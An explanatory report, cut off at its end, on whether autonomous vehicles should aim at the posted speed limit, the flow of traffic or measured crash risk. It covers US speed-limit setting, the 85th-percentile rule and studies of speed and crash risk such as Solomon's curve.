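# Legal speed limits and measured safety as targets for autonomous vehicles and other AI systems

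## What could an autonomous vehicle aim at when it chooses a speed?

A speed limit is the legal maximum speed for vehicles on a stretch of road. Britain introduced the first numerical limit for powered vehicles in 1861, at 10 mph, and most countries now have them, mainly to reduce traffic deaths and injuries. Drivers often exceed them. *National Traffic Speeds Survey III* (De Leonardis, Huey and Green, 2018) measured the speeds of more than 12 million vehicles at 677 sites across the United States in 2015. Among vehicles with open road ahead, about two thirds were over the limit.

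An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck driven by software, and its makers have to decide how it chooses its speed. A human driver may drift up to 50 mph in a 45 mph zone without deciding to, because everyone else is doing it. An autonomous vehicle's speed comes either from a rule that an engineer wrote or from training on recordings of human drivers, which passes on their habits. Either way, the same choice applies across a whole fleet.

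An autonomous vehicle could aim to obey the speed limit, which is the obvious answer and may be the right one. Legislatures and road agencies set limits largely for safety, so the vehicle could instead aim at safety directly and drive at whatever speed crash evidence indicates is safest. It could also aim to keep pace with the cars around it. People often confuse these aims, as when someone defends driving at 52 in a 45 zone as "normal" and means that it is safe.

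### Measuring speed on a road

The posted limit is the maximum legal speed shown on a road's signs. Most US states also have some form of the basic speed rule. *Managing Speed*, the National Academies' 1998 review of the research, describes this rule as a ban on driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent under the conditions", which include weather, visibility, traffic and the state of the road. A driver below the posted limit can therefore still break the law, so the review found no commonly accepted definition of compliance with speed rules. Here, compliance means only driving at or below the posted limit.

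Free-flow speed is the speed drivers choose when traffic and signals do not hold them back. To measure it with a radar gun, an observer must exclude vehicles that are less than four seconds behind the car in front, braking, or near a police car with its lights flashing. Most automatic counters cannot exclude these vehicles, so their readings are lower than the true free-flow speed.

The 85th-percentile speed is the speed at or below which 85% of free-flowing vehicles travel, and traffic engineers have long used it as a starting point for setting limits. Speed dispersion is how widely free-flow speeds on a road spread around their mean. It is usually measured by the standard deviation, and on most roads the 85th-percentile speed is about one standard deviation above the mean.

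This example uses an imaginary city arterial, a main road that carries through traffic, with a posted limit of 45 mph. Its free-flow speeds follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 48 mph and a standard deviation of 6 mph. TxDOT's *Statistical Rationale*, part of the Texas transport department's instructions for speed studies, treats the normal curve as the result of randomly sampling traffic. Real traffic only approximates this curve, but closely enough for the arithmetic here.

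On this road, the 45 mph limit is half a standard deviation below the mean speed. If speeds are normally distributed, 31% of drivers are at or below the limit and 69% are speeding. About 37% exceed the limit by more than 5 mph and 12% by more than 10. De Leonardis and colleagues report that in free-flowing traffic on major arterials nationwide, 59% exceed the limit, 36% by more than 5 mph and 18% by more than 10. The example road therefore has somewhat more speeding than the average major arterial, but less speeding by more than 10 mph.

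Its dispersion is fairly high for a city street. The National Academies review gives typical standard deviations of 3.7 to 4.3 mph for urban streets and 5.6 to 6.8 mph for freeways. The national survey reports about 13 mph for major arterials, but it pools country highways with city streets, so most of that figure reflects differences between roads rather than between drivers on the same road.

### Who is driving

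"Autonomous" covers two kinds of system, and the difference between them matters a great deal for the choice of speed. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, tells companies which crashes to report in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel is the standard example. A driver assistance system may steer and control speed at the same time, but the human has to stay fully engaged throughout. Driver assistance systems are far more common, and manufacturers have already put them on millions of vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

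The definitions use a scale from the engineering body SAE that runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a system that can drive anywhere. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Automated driving starts at Level 3, where a human must still be ready to take over on request. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to the feature in use, so one car can offer features at several levels. It defines the human's role by the system's design rather than the human's behavior, so someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver.

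A person using driver assistance can set the speed, override it and answer for it. Passengers in a vehicle with a Level 4 or 5 automated driving system do none of this, so only the developer chooses what the system aims at when it sets the speed.

### Three candidate targets

The posted limit has the advantage of being a definite number. The vehicle can read it from a map or a sign, and anyone with a radar gun can check whether the vehicle complied. On the example road, the limit is 45 mph at any hour and in any weather.

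The speed of surrounding traffic can be defined in several ways. Under the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA)'s national manual on traffic signs, "operating speed" might mean the average, the 85th percentile or the pace, which is the 10 mph band that holds the most vehicles. On the example road, the average is 48 mph and the 85th percentile is 54.2 mph (48 plus 1.036 standard deviations), so a developer who promises to "go with the flow" could mean either of two speeds about 6 mph apart. The pace runs from 43 to 53 mph and holds about 60% of the traffic.

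The speed that measured risk favours takes more work to define. Suppose that crashes come in several types, such as rear-end collisions and collisions with pedestrians. For each type, let λ(v) be the number of crashes per mile that a vehicle has at speed v, and let s(v) be the average harm in one of them. The expected harm per mile is then

H(v) = λ₁(v)·s₁(v) + λ₂(v)·s₂(v) + …

and a risk-based planner would prefer speeds at which H is low. Speed can affect both how often crashes happen and how bad they are, and researchers disagree about how much of the danger comes from speed itself and how much from differing from other traffic. So the figure for the example road has to stay open for now.

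| Candidate target | Speed on the example road | Share of drivers going faster | Time per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted limit | 45 mph | 69% | 80 seconds |
| Mean free-flow speed | 48 mph | 50% | 75 seconds |
| 85th-percentile speed | 54.2 mph | 15% | 66 seconds |
| Speed that measured risk favours | open | open | open |

Even with perfect data, H(v) would not determine a speed, because a vehicle that never travels has no crashes, but people want to travel. Somebody has to decide either how much harm is acceptable to save a minute of travel time or how much risk is acceptable per mile. A single total also doesn't show who is harmed. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists among the problems with such totals that risk can shift from one group to another while the total falls. For example, a speed policy could reduce total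 harm by protecting car occupants while injuring more pedestrians.

The risk-based speed also changes with circumstances, unlike a posted limit. On the same street, it should be lower when children are walking home from school than at three in the morning. It may differ between vehicles too, because H is different for a machine that reacts faster than a person or sees less well in rain.

### Common speeds and safe speeds

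TxDOT's *Determining the 85th Percentile Speed* gives a respectable argument that the speeds most drivers choose are safe. The argument assumes that most drivers are reasonable and prudent, do not want to crash, and want to arrive as soon as they can. The speed that 85% of them stay within in good weather and visibility may therefore count as the maximum safe speed for that place. Drivers on a road also know things about it that a distant official does not.

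Drivers probably want to avoid crashing, but that limits their speed only as far as they can perceive the danger and stand to suffer from it. Crashes are rare enough that someone can drive too fast for years without anything happening to correct the habit. Part of the risk also falls on pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, which the National Academies review gives as one of the main reasons for regulating speed. *Setting Speed Limits*, guidance from the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), warns that wide lanes and long sight lines can prompt drivers to go too fast for the place. ITE concludes that the 85th-percentile speed describes existing behaviour and does not by itself establish what speed is appropriate.

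In the national survey, the 85th-percentile speed of free-flowing traffic on major arterials rose by 5.6 mph between 2009 and 2015. This is awkward for the Texas theory, which, taken literally, implies that the maximum safe speed on those roads rose by the same amount. Some of the rise may be an artefact, because De Leonardis and colleagues selected their sites differently from the earlier survey. But if drivers really did speed up, that alone would have raised the maximum speed the theory counts as safe.

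The posted limit is not necessarily safe either. *Designing for Target Speed, Volume 2* (National Academies, 2026), a guide for road designers, cites a warning from the Massachusetts transport department that a road's features and uses change over the years, so a driver who keeps to the limit may still be going too fast for the road.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The posted speed limit is a legal proxy for safe driving, an easily checked stand-in for something hard to measure. A police officer can measure a car's speed in a second, but one uneventful trip isn't enough to establish that the car was driven safely.

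A proxy works as long as it stays correlated with the thing it stands for, but optimizing for the proxy tends to weaken that correlation. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. It is usually summarized as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." A driver who treats 45 mph as a rough guide will slow down in bad weather, but a machine built to hold 45 mph wherever the sign allows it will keep driving at that speed.

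Suppose fog on the example road cuts visibility to 60 metres, and that the vehicle's sensors see no further than a person would. Highway designers calculate the distance a vehicle needs to stop as

d = 0.278·t·V + V² / (254·f)

where d is in metres, t is the reaction time in seconds, V is the speed in km/h and f is the friction between tyres and road. The first term is the distance covered before the brakes come on, and the second is the braking distance. At 45 mph, which is 72.4 km/h, with the designers' cautious reaction time of 2.5 seconds and a friction of 0.3 for a wet road, the vehicle needs 119 metres. If a stalled car appears at 60 metres, the vehicle hits it at about 42 mph. To stop in time it would have to be doing 29 mph or less.

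Even with a machine's faster reaction time of half a second, the vehicle in the fog needs 79 metres to stop from 45 mph, and the highest speed at which it avoids the crash is 39 mph. At 45 mph it crashes while complying with the posted limit. It breaks the basic speed rule, which the law uses to cover cases that the posted limit misses, but that rule doesn't give a programmer a specific speed to use as a target.

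The same problem can affect statistics that people use to judge safety. Companies testing automated vehicles in California had to report disengagements, the times when the software stopped driving or the test driver took over, and outsiders used the counts to rank the companies. A company could improve its count by making better software, but also by moving its tests to quieter streets or by telling its test drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which makes testing more dangerous. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports that Kyle Vogt, co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, complained that the metric encouraged companies to test in easier places. Vogt was not neutral, since Cruise tested in heavy San Francisco traffic, which made its count look worse, but the incentive is clear. The California DMV, the state agency that collected the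 reports, later proposed replacing them with measures that give "a more precise picture of safety-relevant events".

Compliance figures are even easier to improve. If the city replaces the 45 mph signs on the example road with 50 mph signs and every driver keeps driving at the same speed, compliance rises from 31% to 63%. FHWA saw the same effect on real roads, where recorded violations fell after officials raised limits, even though drivers barely changed their speeds.

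Crash counts are closer than either of these to what people care about, but they are still a proxy. They depend on where the vehicles drove, how far, and which crashes somebody had to report. In June 2025 NHTSA introduced a damage threshold, generally $1,000, for reports of minor crashes involving automated driving systems, so a company's reported total can fall even if its vehicles drive the same way as before.

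## How are speed limits set, and how much safety evidence is in them?

In the United States, speed limits are set in two ways. A state legislature can set a statutory limit, a default for a whole class of road that applies even where there is no sign. Or a road agency can set a limit for one stretch of road, called a speed zone, after an engineer has studied it. The *Speed Limit Setting Handbook* (Schroeder, Neuner and colleagues, 2025), FHWA's guide for those engineers, gives 20 mph in residential areas, 25 mph in business districts and 55 mph on two-lane highways as examples of defaults. A default is based on the assumption that all roads of one kind are safe up to the same speed in ideal conditions. Nobody has to examine the particular road, so the limit reflects no evidence about that road beyond its type.

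The limit in a speed zone should reflect more safety evidence, because someone has examined the road. How much more depends largely on how the engineer used the 85th-percentile speed.

### A speed study, step by step

The engineer first chooses where to measure speeds. Cars slow down for traffic signals, so FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the national manual on traffic signs, recommends sites about half a mile from any signal, or midway between signals that are less than a mile apart. Automatic counters should run for at least 24 hours on a typical day. An observer with a radar gun instead aims to measure a set number of cars, which is 125 in each direction in Texas and 100 in Massachusetts and Ohio. Texas and Massachusetts let the observer stop after two hours, and Ohio after one, even if too few cars have passed, so the result on a quiet road may be based on a few dozen drivers.

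The sample should include only free-flowing vehicles, and it can still be biased. Observers tend to notice unusually fast or slow cars, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest timing every third, fifth or tenth vehicle. Drivers with radar detectors may brake before the observer gets a reading, and any driver may brake for a parked car that looks like a police car.

To find the 85th percentile, the engineer ranks the speeds from slowest to fastest and counts up until 85% of the vehicles are included. With 125 cars, that is the 107th. On the example road from the previous section, the 85th percentile should be about 54 mph, against a posted limit of 45. With that many cars, the margin of error from chance alone is about 1.6 mph either way, at 95% confidence. Equipment error can be larger, since Ohio accepts any device that is accurate to within 10%, which at 54 mph is more than 5 mph.

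American speed limits must be multiples of 5 mph, so the engineer rounds 54 mph up to 55. An engineer who stopped at this step would raise the limit on the example road by 10 mph without reading any crash reports.

The agency then adjusts the limit for other factors, such as crash history and road geometry. FHWA recommends looking at crashes over at least 12 months, and Schroeder and colleagues prefer three to five years, since one year rarely has enough crashes to show a pattern. Repeated severe crashes can justify a lower limit, and so can the road's geometry. If a road's sight distances suit a design speed of 55 mph, the agency typically posts 45 to leave a margin. If the example road is one of these, a 55 mph limit would leave no margin. Texas is less cautious. TxDOT's *Guidelines for Selecting Speed Limits* accepts a limit based on the 85th percentile speed even where drivers exceed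 the road's inferred design speed.

Pedestrians are harder to account for. Crossings, bus stops and shops are reasons to set a lower limit, but a low pedestrian count doesn't show that few people want to walk there, because fast traffic may be keeping them away.

Some states prescribe how to make these adjustments, and elsewhere the engineer uses judgement. Schroeder and colleagues work out speed limits for three invented roads, and the results vary widely. USLIMITS2 and the SLS Tool in the table are computer programs that recommend limits. All speeds are in mph.

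| Invented road | Posted | Median speed | 85th percentile | 85th, rounded to nearest 5 | USLIMITS2 | SLS Tool | Schroeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural arterial | 45 | 48 | 53 | 55 | 50 | 50 | Keep 45, add safety features |
| Urban arterial | 35 | 37 | 42 | 40 | 35 | 30 | Probably lower; target 25 or less |
| Suburban freeway | 60 | 62 | 68 | 70 | 70 | 60 | Keep 60 |

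The rural arterial has almost the same speeds as the example road, and an engineer could defend a limit of 45, 50 or 55 mph for it. The answers for the urban arterial range from 25 to 40 mph, although everyone has the same data, including the deaths of two pedestrians and a cyclist in five years. Even the 25 is not firm, because the handbook's general table of target speeds allows up to 45 mph on an urban arterial.

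### The rule in the national manual

The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) is the national standard for signs, signals and road markings. In 1971, it first listed the 85th percentile speed among the factors for engineers to consider when setting a limit. The 2000 edition recommended basing the limit on that speed and made the other factors optional.

Many agencies did not follow the 85th-percentile rule. NCUTCD's *Application of 85th Percentile Speed to Designation of Altered Speed Limits* (2007), from a national committee that proposes changes to the manual, describes agencies setting limits based on the optional factors with little or no regard for the percentile. So even when the rule was at its strongest, posted limits did not reliably show how fast people drove.

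In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the 85th percentile rule in a study of speeding. According to Murphy's *More states are moving away from the 85th percentile rule to set speeds*, the board concluded that there is "not strong evidence" that the 85th percentile is the speed with the lowest crash involvement on all types of road. The board did not conclude that the 85th percentile is dangerous, and it may still be the safest speed on some roads. But an engineer or programmer can't assume that it is the safest speed on a road just because most drivers there stay below it.

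The NTSB asked FHWA to rewrite the manual. According to NCHRP's *Development of a Posted Speed Limit Setting Procedure and Tool*, a review from the national highway research programme, the board wanted FHWA to

- make the optional factors compulsory
- require engineers to check their results with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules
- delete the advice, by then in the manual, that limits should be within 5 mph of the 85th percentile
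- bring in limits based on what a human body can survive, at least for urban roads.

FHWA partly reduced the role of the 85th-percentile speed in the manual's 11th edition, published in December 2023. The new edition turns the former options into recommendations, and it allows but doesn't require engineers to use expert systems and survivability methods. On urban and suburban arterials, and on rural arterials that serve as a town's main street, the percentile now "should not be used to set speed limits without consideration of all factors" on the manual's list. On freeways, expressways and rural highways, the limit still "should be within 5 mph of the 85th-percentile speed" if the engineer finds no reason in the other factors to choose differently and has considered ways to slow traffic.

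Neither passage is binding, because both say "should", which the manual uses for recommendations, and it uses "shall" for requirements. An agency that creates a speed zone must still carry out an engineering study that considers the road's context. The example road is an urban arterial, so its 54 mph figure is no longer enough to justify a new sign.

A revision dated December 2025 did not change any of this. FHWA's notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes the changes as technical, with "no substantive impact". The only changes that FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* lists in the section on speed limit signs are a corrected misspelling of "percentile" and a fuller title for a reference book. The next edition is due by December 2027, according to *The 11th Edition of the MUTCD Two Years Later* by NACTO, an association of city transport officials.

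FHWA gave the states two years from January 2024 to adopt the 11th edition, but some had already begun to loosen the 85th-percentile rule. A 2021 California law gave local authorities and the state's transport department, Caltrans, more freedom to lower limits, but a 2023 Caltrans draft of the state's manual still describes limits as "normally set near the 85th-percentile speed". The Washington Administrative Code's *Speed limit sign (R2-1)* treats the percentile as one of several factors, and Murphy reports that Ohio now considers walking, cycling and land use. Texas still tells its engineers to base limits on the 85th percentile.

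In Florida, the 85th percentile speed can override an engineer's judgment. The state does not authorize limits more than 8 mph below it, which would rule out the 45 mph sign on the example road. Schroeder and colleagues describe a study of Hesperides Road in Lake Wales, where the 85th percentile speed of westbound traffic in a 45 mph zone was 56 mph. The engineer had to recommend a higher limit for part of the zone and could choose only where it would begin. The engineer chose the point where buildings thin out to one side of the road. The engineer also reviewed five years of crash history, but it had little influence on the result. Of the 105 crashes, 11 involved speed and four were fatal, and none of the fatal crashes involved speed.

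### Other ways to set a limit

Some countries set limits by starting with the road's features rather than drivers' speeds. Under a 2003 New Zealand policy, engineers scored each 100-metre section for side roads, buildings, parking, pedestrians and geometry, then used a flow chart to turn the average score into a limit. On a rural road, an average of at least 6 but less than 11 gave a limit of 70 km/h. New Zealand replaced that method in 2016. Canadian guidelines also score the road's risks, and use the 85th percentile speed only as a check. NCHRP notes that such methods can produce limits far below the speeds people drive, so an agency that uses them may have to rebuild the road or pay for more policing.

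Expert systems combine drivers' speeds with facts about the road. USLIMITS2 is a free web tool whose rules came from two groups of specialists. For a city street, the user enters the median and 85th-percentile speeds, traffic volume, crashes, and the numbers of driveways and signals, and rates walking and cycling as either "high" or "not high". The program shows a warning if the 85th percentile on an ordinary road in a built-up area is over 52 mph, so it would show one for the example road. The SLS Tool is a spreadsheet from a later research project, NCHRP 17-76. It divides roads into four groups, and the group determines whether the calculation uses the median or the 85th percentile and how it rounds the result.

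These tools improve on unaided judgement by giving the same answer to everyone who enters the same data, but they contain less crash evidence than one might expect. USLIMITS2 compares a road's crash rate with the average for similar roads, which can show that the road is unusually dangerous. The comparison does not estimate how many crashes the road would have at 40 mph instead of 50, which a risk-based planner needs to know.

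Under the Safe System approach, used in Sweden, the Netherlands and Australia, engineers work out which crashes are likely on a road and set the limit at a speed at which people would survive them. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of a 20 mph limit on urban roads where people walk and cycle among cars, with changes to the road that make drivers keep to it. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 45 mph has about five times as much as at 20 mph.

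Car occupants can survive faster crashes than pedestrians can, but their protection also has limits. Schroeder and colleagues cite tests in which researchers crashed cars at 40, 50 and 56 mph. At 40 mph, the driver's space stayed almost intact. At 50 mph, the door opening, dashboard and foot area visibly deformed, and the dummy's head went through the airbag and hit the steering wheel. At 56 mph, the dummy's sensors also registered severe neck injuries.

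This is better evidence about safety than an 85th-percentile speed, but it covers only one of the two parts of the expected harm H(v). Safe System limits address s(v), the harm in a crash, much more than λ(v), how often crashes happen. They could require a very low speed on a street where cars almost never hit anyone. They also don't assign a value to travel time, which is why NCHRP expects some places to reject them.

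One method sets the limit at the speed with the lowest total cost to society, counting crashes, travel time, vehicle costs, noise and pollution. Of these methods, it comes closest to basing the limit on measured risk, but no road authority had adopted it when NCHRP compared them.

### The case for the 85th percentile

Supporters of the 85th percentile argue that people respect a limit only if it seems reasonable. FHWA advises that a limit should be acceptable to most drivers and should separate high-risk from low-risk behaviour. TxDOT gives an example in which a limit 7 mph below the 85th percentile would "unfairly penalize" a quarter of drivers. The effect is larger on this report's example road, where 54% of drivers break the 45 mph limit at speeds that the 85th-percentile rule would count as reasonable.

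This argument depends on those drivers being reasonable, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt. The agency can also bring traffic closer to the posted limit by changing the road or its enforcement. FHWA now recommends that engineers consider these changes when drivers go well over the limit and the setting doesn't support a higher one.

The supporters' most practical argument is about enforcement. Police can't stop 69% of the drivers on a road, but with a 55 mph limit, only 12% of drivers on the example road would be speeding, and officers could concentrate on them. The reply is that the number of drivers police can stop has no bearing on how dangerous 50 mph is. That number matters even less for an automated vehicle, because its developer can make it obey any limit.

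The remaining argument is that setting a limit at the 85th percentile brings drivers' speeds closer together and so prevents crashes. Many engineers believed this, based on crash studies from the 1960s. It works only if raising the limit narrows the spread of speeds and the narrower spread prevents more harm than the extra speed causes, and neither is guaranteed. On the invented freeway in the table, the median and the 85th percentile both rose by 4 mph after the agency raised the limit, so they were as far apart as before.

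### How a limit can push itself up

Critics' most common complaint about the rule is that it creates a feedback loop, in which a higher limit encourages faster driving and engineers then use the faster speeds to justify raising the limit again. On that freeway, the limit three years earlier was 55 and the 85th percentile speed was 64. The agency raised the limit to 60, and the 85th percentile speed rose to 68. An engineer who applied the rule again would now post 70.

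How far the loop goes depends on how strongly drivers respond to signs. Suppose that for every 1 mph added to the limit, the 85th percentile rises by k mph. If it starts g mph above the limit and the agency closes the gap, drivers open a new gap of k·g. After repeated studies, the limit has risen by a total of

g + k·g + k²·g + … = g / (1 − k)

as long as k is less than 1. On the example road g is 9.2 mph. If k is 0.1, the limit settles at about 55 mph, roughly where a single study would have put it. If k is 0.5, it ends up at about 63.

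The k of 0.8 comes from a freeway example that Schroeder and colleagues invented. FHWA found that drivers on the real roads in the previous section barely changed their speeds after a limit went up, which suggests a much smaller k. With a k that small, the loop is real but weak, and critics who describe it as a runaway process overstate it.

Limits can still rise gradually without any feedback loop if drivers speed up for another reason, such as quieter cars or a widened road. As a partial remedy, FHWA recommends in the current manual that the engineer consider ways to slow traffic when past studies show the percentile speed rising steadily.

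### What a machine can infer from the sign

A posted speed limit of 45 may be a statewide default that nobody has checked against that road, a rounded 85th percentile of drivers' speeds, or a limit that the city lowered after a child died. A vehicle can read the legal maximum from the sign in each case, but what that limit indicates about risk depends on how the agency set it, which the sign doesn't show.

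A speed limit based on the 85th-percentile speed mainly measures how fast people drove on that road on the day of the study. An automated vehicle can measure the traffic around it, so the limit adds little information.

A speed limit is more informative when it is surprisingly low. If a wide, straight road has a 25 mph sign, there is probably a reason that the vehicle's sensors can't see, such as a school or a bad crash record. It makes sense for a planner to become more cautious when the limit is much lower than the look of the road would suggest. A high limit isn't good evidence that the speed is safe, because the agency may have set it to match existing traffic speeds, and because limits are meant for normal conditions. The sign may also be out of date. FHWA recommends a new study after a road changes significantly, but a sign doesn't show when the last study took place.

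An autonomous vehicle also can't learn from a speed limit sign how quickly risk rises with speed. The sign would be the same whether expected harm was slightly higher at 50 mph than at 45 or much higher. The yellow advisory plaques at sharp bends are a little better in this respect. They are not legally binding, but engineers base them on the shape of the road, so they carry direct information about what a vehicle can physically do there.

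Much of the missing information is written down, because FHWA requires engineers to document their studies. A good file contains the measured speeds, the crash history and the reasons for the chosen limit. A developer that already maps every street in a city could ask the road agency for these files and then treat a 45 mph limit set after three pedestrian deaths differently from one that nobody has ever checked.

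## Does danger come from speed or from differing from other traffic?

A vehicle that keeps to the 45 mph limit on the example road is 3 mph slower than the average car and 9 mph slower than a car at the 85th-percentile speed. On a freeway the gap can be 10 mph or more. The vehicle is among the safest on the road if danger comes mainly from speed, but it is a hazard if danger comes mainly from differing from other traffic. In the second case, its developer has a safety argument for breaking the limit.

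The belief that slow drivers are dangerous goes back largely to one American government study.

### Solomon's curve

*Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (Solomon, 1964) compared nearly 10,000 drivers who had crashed with 290,000 drivers passing along the same roads. The crashes happened over three or four years on 35 stretches of highway, totaling 600 miles, in 11 states. Most of the stretches were two-lane roads with side roads and driveways, and only one limited entry and exit to ramps.

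Field teams measured the passing drivers' speeds with hidden equipment. For the drivers who crashed, Solomon had to rely on accident reports, in which police officers, witnesses or the drivers themselves estimated how fast the vehicle had been going before the crash. About 21% of the reports gave no speed, so Solomon estimated the missing speeds from other facts about the driver and vehicle.

For each band of speeds, Solomon divided the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles that all vehicles drove at those speeds. These are some of the daytime results, per 100 million miles:

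| Speed before the crash | Vehicles in crashes | People injured |
|---|---|---|
| 22 mph or less | 43,238 | 10,161 |
| 38–42 mph | 223 | 59 |
| 48–52 mph | 127 | 56 |
| 58–62 mph | 95 | 53 |
| 63–72 mph | 84 | 58 |
| 73 mph or more | 139 | 175 |

Solomon then plotted the crash rate against the difference between a vehicle's speed and the average for its stretch of road. The plot was U-shaped and is now known as the Solomon curve. Solomon concluded that drivers were more likely to crash the more their speed differed from the average in either direction. The bottom of the U was usually 5 or 10 mph above the average speed, so the curve, taken literally, favors driving somewhat faster than other traffic over keeping pace with it.

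The injury column supports a different conclusion, because injuries per mile changed little between 38 and 72 mph. As speed rose, vehicles crashed less often but each crash injured more people. In the notation of the first section, λ fell while s rose. Drivers at about 40 mph crashed 1.8 times as often per mile as drivers at about 50, with almost the same number of injuries. Above 72 mph injuries tripled, and at night the death rate at those speeds was nearly 20 times the night-time average.

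Julie Cirillo found a similar curve on interstate freeways in 1968, using data on 2,000 vehicles in daytime crashes. Cirillo counted only crashes between vehicles going in the same direction, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998). Speed differences should matter most in those crashes, so the curve can't show that slow drivers crash more often overall.

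### Hauer's overtaking argument

In *Accidents, overtaking and speed control* (1971), the traffic-safety researcher Ezra Hauer proposed a reason for the U shape. Slow drivers are overtaken more often, fast drivers overtake more often, and every overtaking is a chance to collide.

The number of overtakings is easy to work out. A car at v mph takes 1/v hours to cover a mile, and another car at u mph takes 1/u hours. The faster car overtakes within that mile if it starts the mile behind the slower one by less than the difference between those times. If q vehicles an hour travel in that direction, the expected number of overtakings per mile, counting those the car makes and those other drivers make past it, is

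N(v) = q × the average of |1/v − 1/u|

where the average is over the speeds u of the other vehicles. An average distance like this is smallest at the median, so a car at the median speed has the fewest overtakings. On the example road, with 600 vehicles an hour in one direction and enough room to pass, the numbers are as follows.

| Speed of the car | Overtakings per mile |
|---|---|
| 38 mph | 3.2 |
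| 45 mph (posted limit) | 1.5 |
| 48 mph (median) | 1.3 |
| 54.2 mph (85th percentile) | 1.8 |

So even if Hauer is right about the cause of crashes, a car at the limit on this road faces little added risk. It has about 13% more overtakings than a car at the median speed, and fewer than a car at the 85th percentile. A car going as slowly as 38 mph would be at greater risk.

Hauer's formula counts opportunities for a crash, and most overtakings are harmless. If overtaking were a major cause of crashes, many crashes should involve vehicles going in the same direction. According to the Federal Highway Administration's review, such crashes made up less than a third of all crashes and 5% of fatal ones in 1996. Many of them probably happened when a driver slowed or stopped for a good reason and someone behind was following too closely. On rural roads, by far the most common crash is a single vehicle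 running off the road.

### Misjudged speeds

Solomon's curve depends on knowing how fast drivers were going before they crashed. The National Academies review describes this as nearly impossible to measure objectively. It found only one study that filmed real crashes and calculated speeds from the video. The study covered 18 collisions at an intersection in Helsinki.

Bad estimates can produce a curve like Solomon's even when speed has no effect on risk. White and Wilson demonstrated this for plausible errors in 1970, as Davis, Davuluri and Pei note in *Speed as a Risk Factor in Serious Run-off-Road Crashes*.

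Suppose that every speed on the example road is equally safe. The drivers who crash then have the same distribution of speeds as everyone else, with a mean of 48 mph and a standard deviation of 6 mph. Suppose also that police estimate the crashed cars' speeds with random errors whose standard deviation is 5 mph. The estimates have a standard deviation of √(6² + 5²), or 7.8 mph, so more crashed cars appear to have been very slow or very fast than really were. When an analyst divides this wider bell curve by the true one, a car at 30 mph or 66 mph appears six times as likely to crash as a car at 48 mph. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 mph, it appears 27 times as likely.

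Solomon knew that drivers might understate their speeds and calculated that the curve would hardly change if they all did so by 5 mph. His calculation doesn't account for random errors in both directions, which produce the false U.

### Turning cars counted as slow cars

A car slowing to turn into a driveway is in a risky position for a few seconds. Solomon's accident reports included such cars, but the field teams measured traffic speeds away from intersections and other places where drivers have to slow down. The turning cars therefore added to the count of low-speed crashes but hardly at all to the count of low-speed miles.

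This matters a lot at the slow end of the curve. In Solomon's figures, vehicles traveling at 22 mph or less covered 0.1% of the daytime miles but made up a fifth of the vehicles in crashes. If drivers actually covered another 1% of their miles at those speeds while turning off the highway or joining it, the crash rate at those speeds would fall from about 43,000 to under 4,000. That is still high, but much of the remaining risk would come from turning across fast traffic.

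Solomon considered part of this problem and estimated that up to half of the slow vehicles' crashes might have happened at intersections. Removing them would have lowered the slow end of the curve only slightly on the graph's logarithmic scale. But removing them corrects only the number of crashes, and the count of miles driven at low speeds was also wrong.

The Research Triangle Institute tried to improve on the earlier studies in 1970, on a state highway in Indiana. Its investigators went to the crash scenes, and sensors in the road surface recorded traffic speeds continuously. They studied 114 crashes involving 216 vehicles. In 36 attempts to match a crashed vehicle to a sensor reading, they succeeded only nine times. Turning vehicles were involved in 44% of the crashes. When the researchers excluded those crashes, the risk was almost the same for any vehicle within 15 mph of the mean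 speed. Much faster and much slower vehicles still had about six times the average risk, compared with several hundred times in the earlier curves.

The freeways Cirillo studied had no driveways, but they did get congested. Davis and colleagues point out that same-direction crashes on freeways tend to happen in congestion, when all the traffic is slow. If the comparison speeds came from free-flowing traffic, the vehicles in those crashes would look unusually slow even if they were going the same speed as the cars around them.

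The U shape appeared again in 1990, when Harkey and colleagues studied 532 crashed vehicles in Colorado and North Carolina. They excluded crashes that happened at intersections or involved alcohol, which deals with some of these objections. But they took the crashed vehicles' speeds from police estimates and compared them with the speeds of free-flowing traffic, so the random errors and the problem with congestion remain.

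Slow human drivers may also crash more often because of whatever makes them drive slowly, such as alcohol. In a study of night-time police stops described in the Federal Highway Administration's review, 48% of drivers who were more than 10 mph below the limit were drunk, compared with 9% of those at least 10 mph above it. An automated vehicle that drives slowly because its software follows the speed limit doesn't share that problem.

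### Roads where speeds vary widely

Other studies compare whole roads or regions instead of individual drivers. In 1985 the economist Charles Lave compared US states and found that death rates rose with the spread of speeds but not with the average speed. Lave concluded that speed limits should aim to reduce the spread by acting against slow drivers as well as fast ones.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison. *Speed as a Risk Factor in Run-off Road Crashes* (Davis, Davuluri and Pei, 2006) cites a result by Davis that crash rates can rise with the spread of speeds whether a driver's own risk rises with speed, falls with it or follows a U-shaped curve.

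A simple case makes this less surprising. Suppose that each driver's risk is proportional to exp(k·v), with k positive, so that slower is always safer. If speeds on a road follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average risk is proportional to

exp(k·μ + k²·σ²/2)

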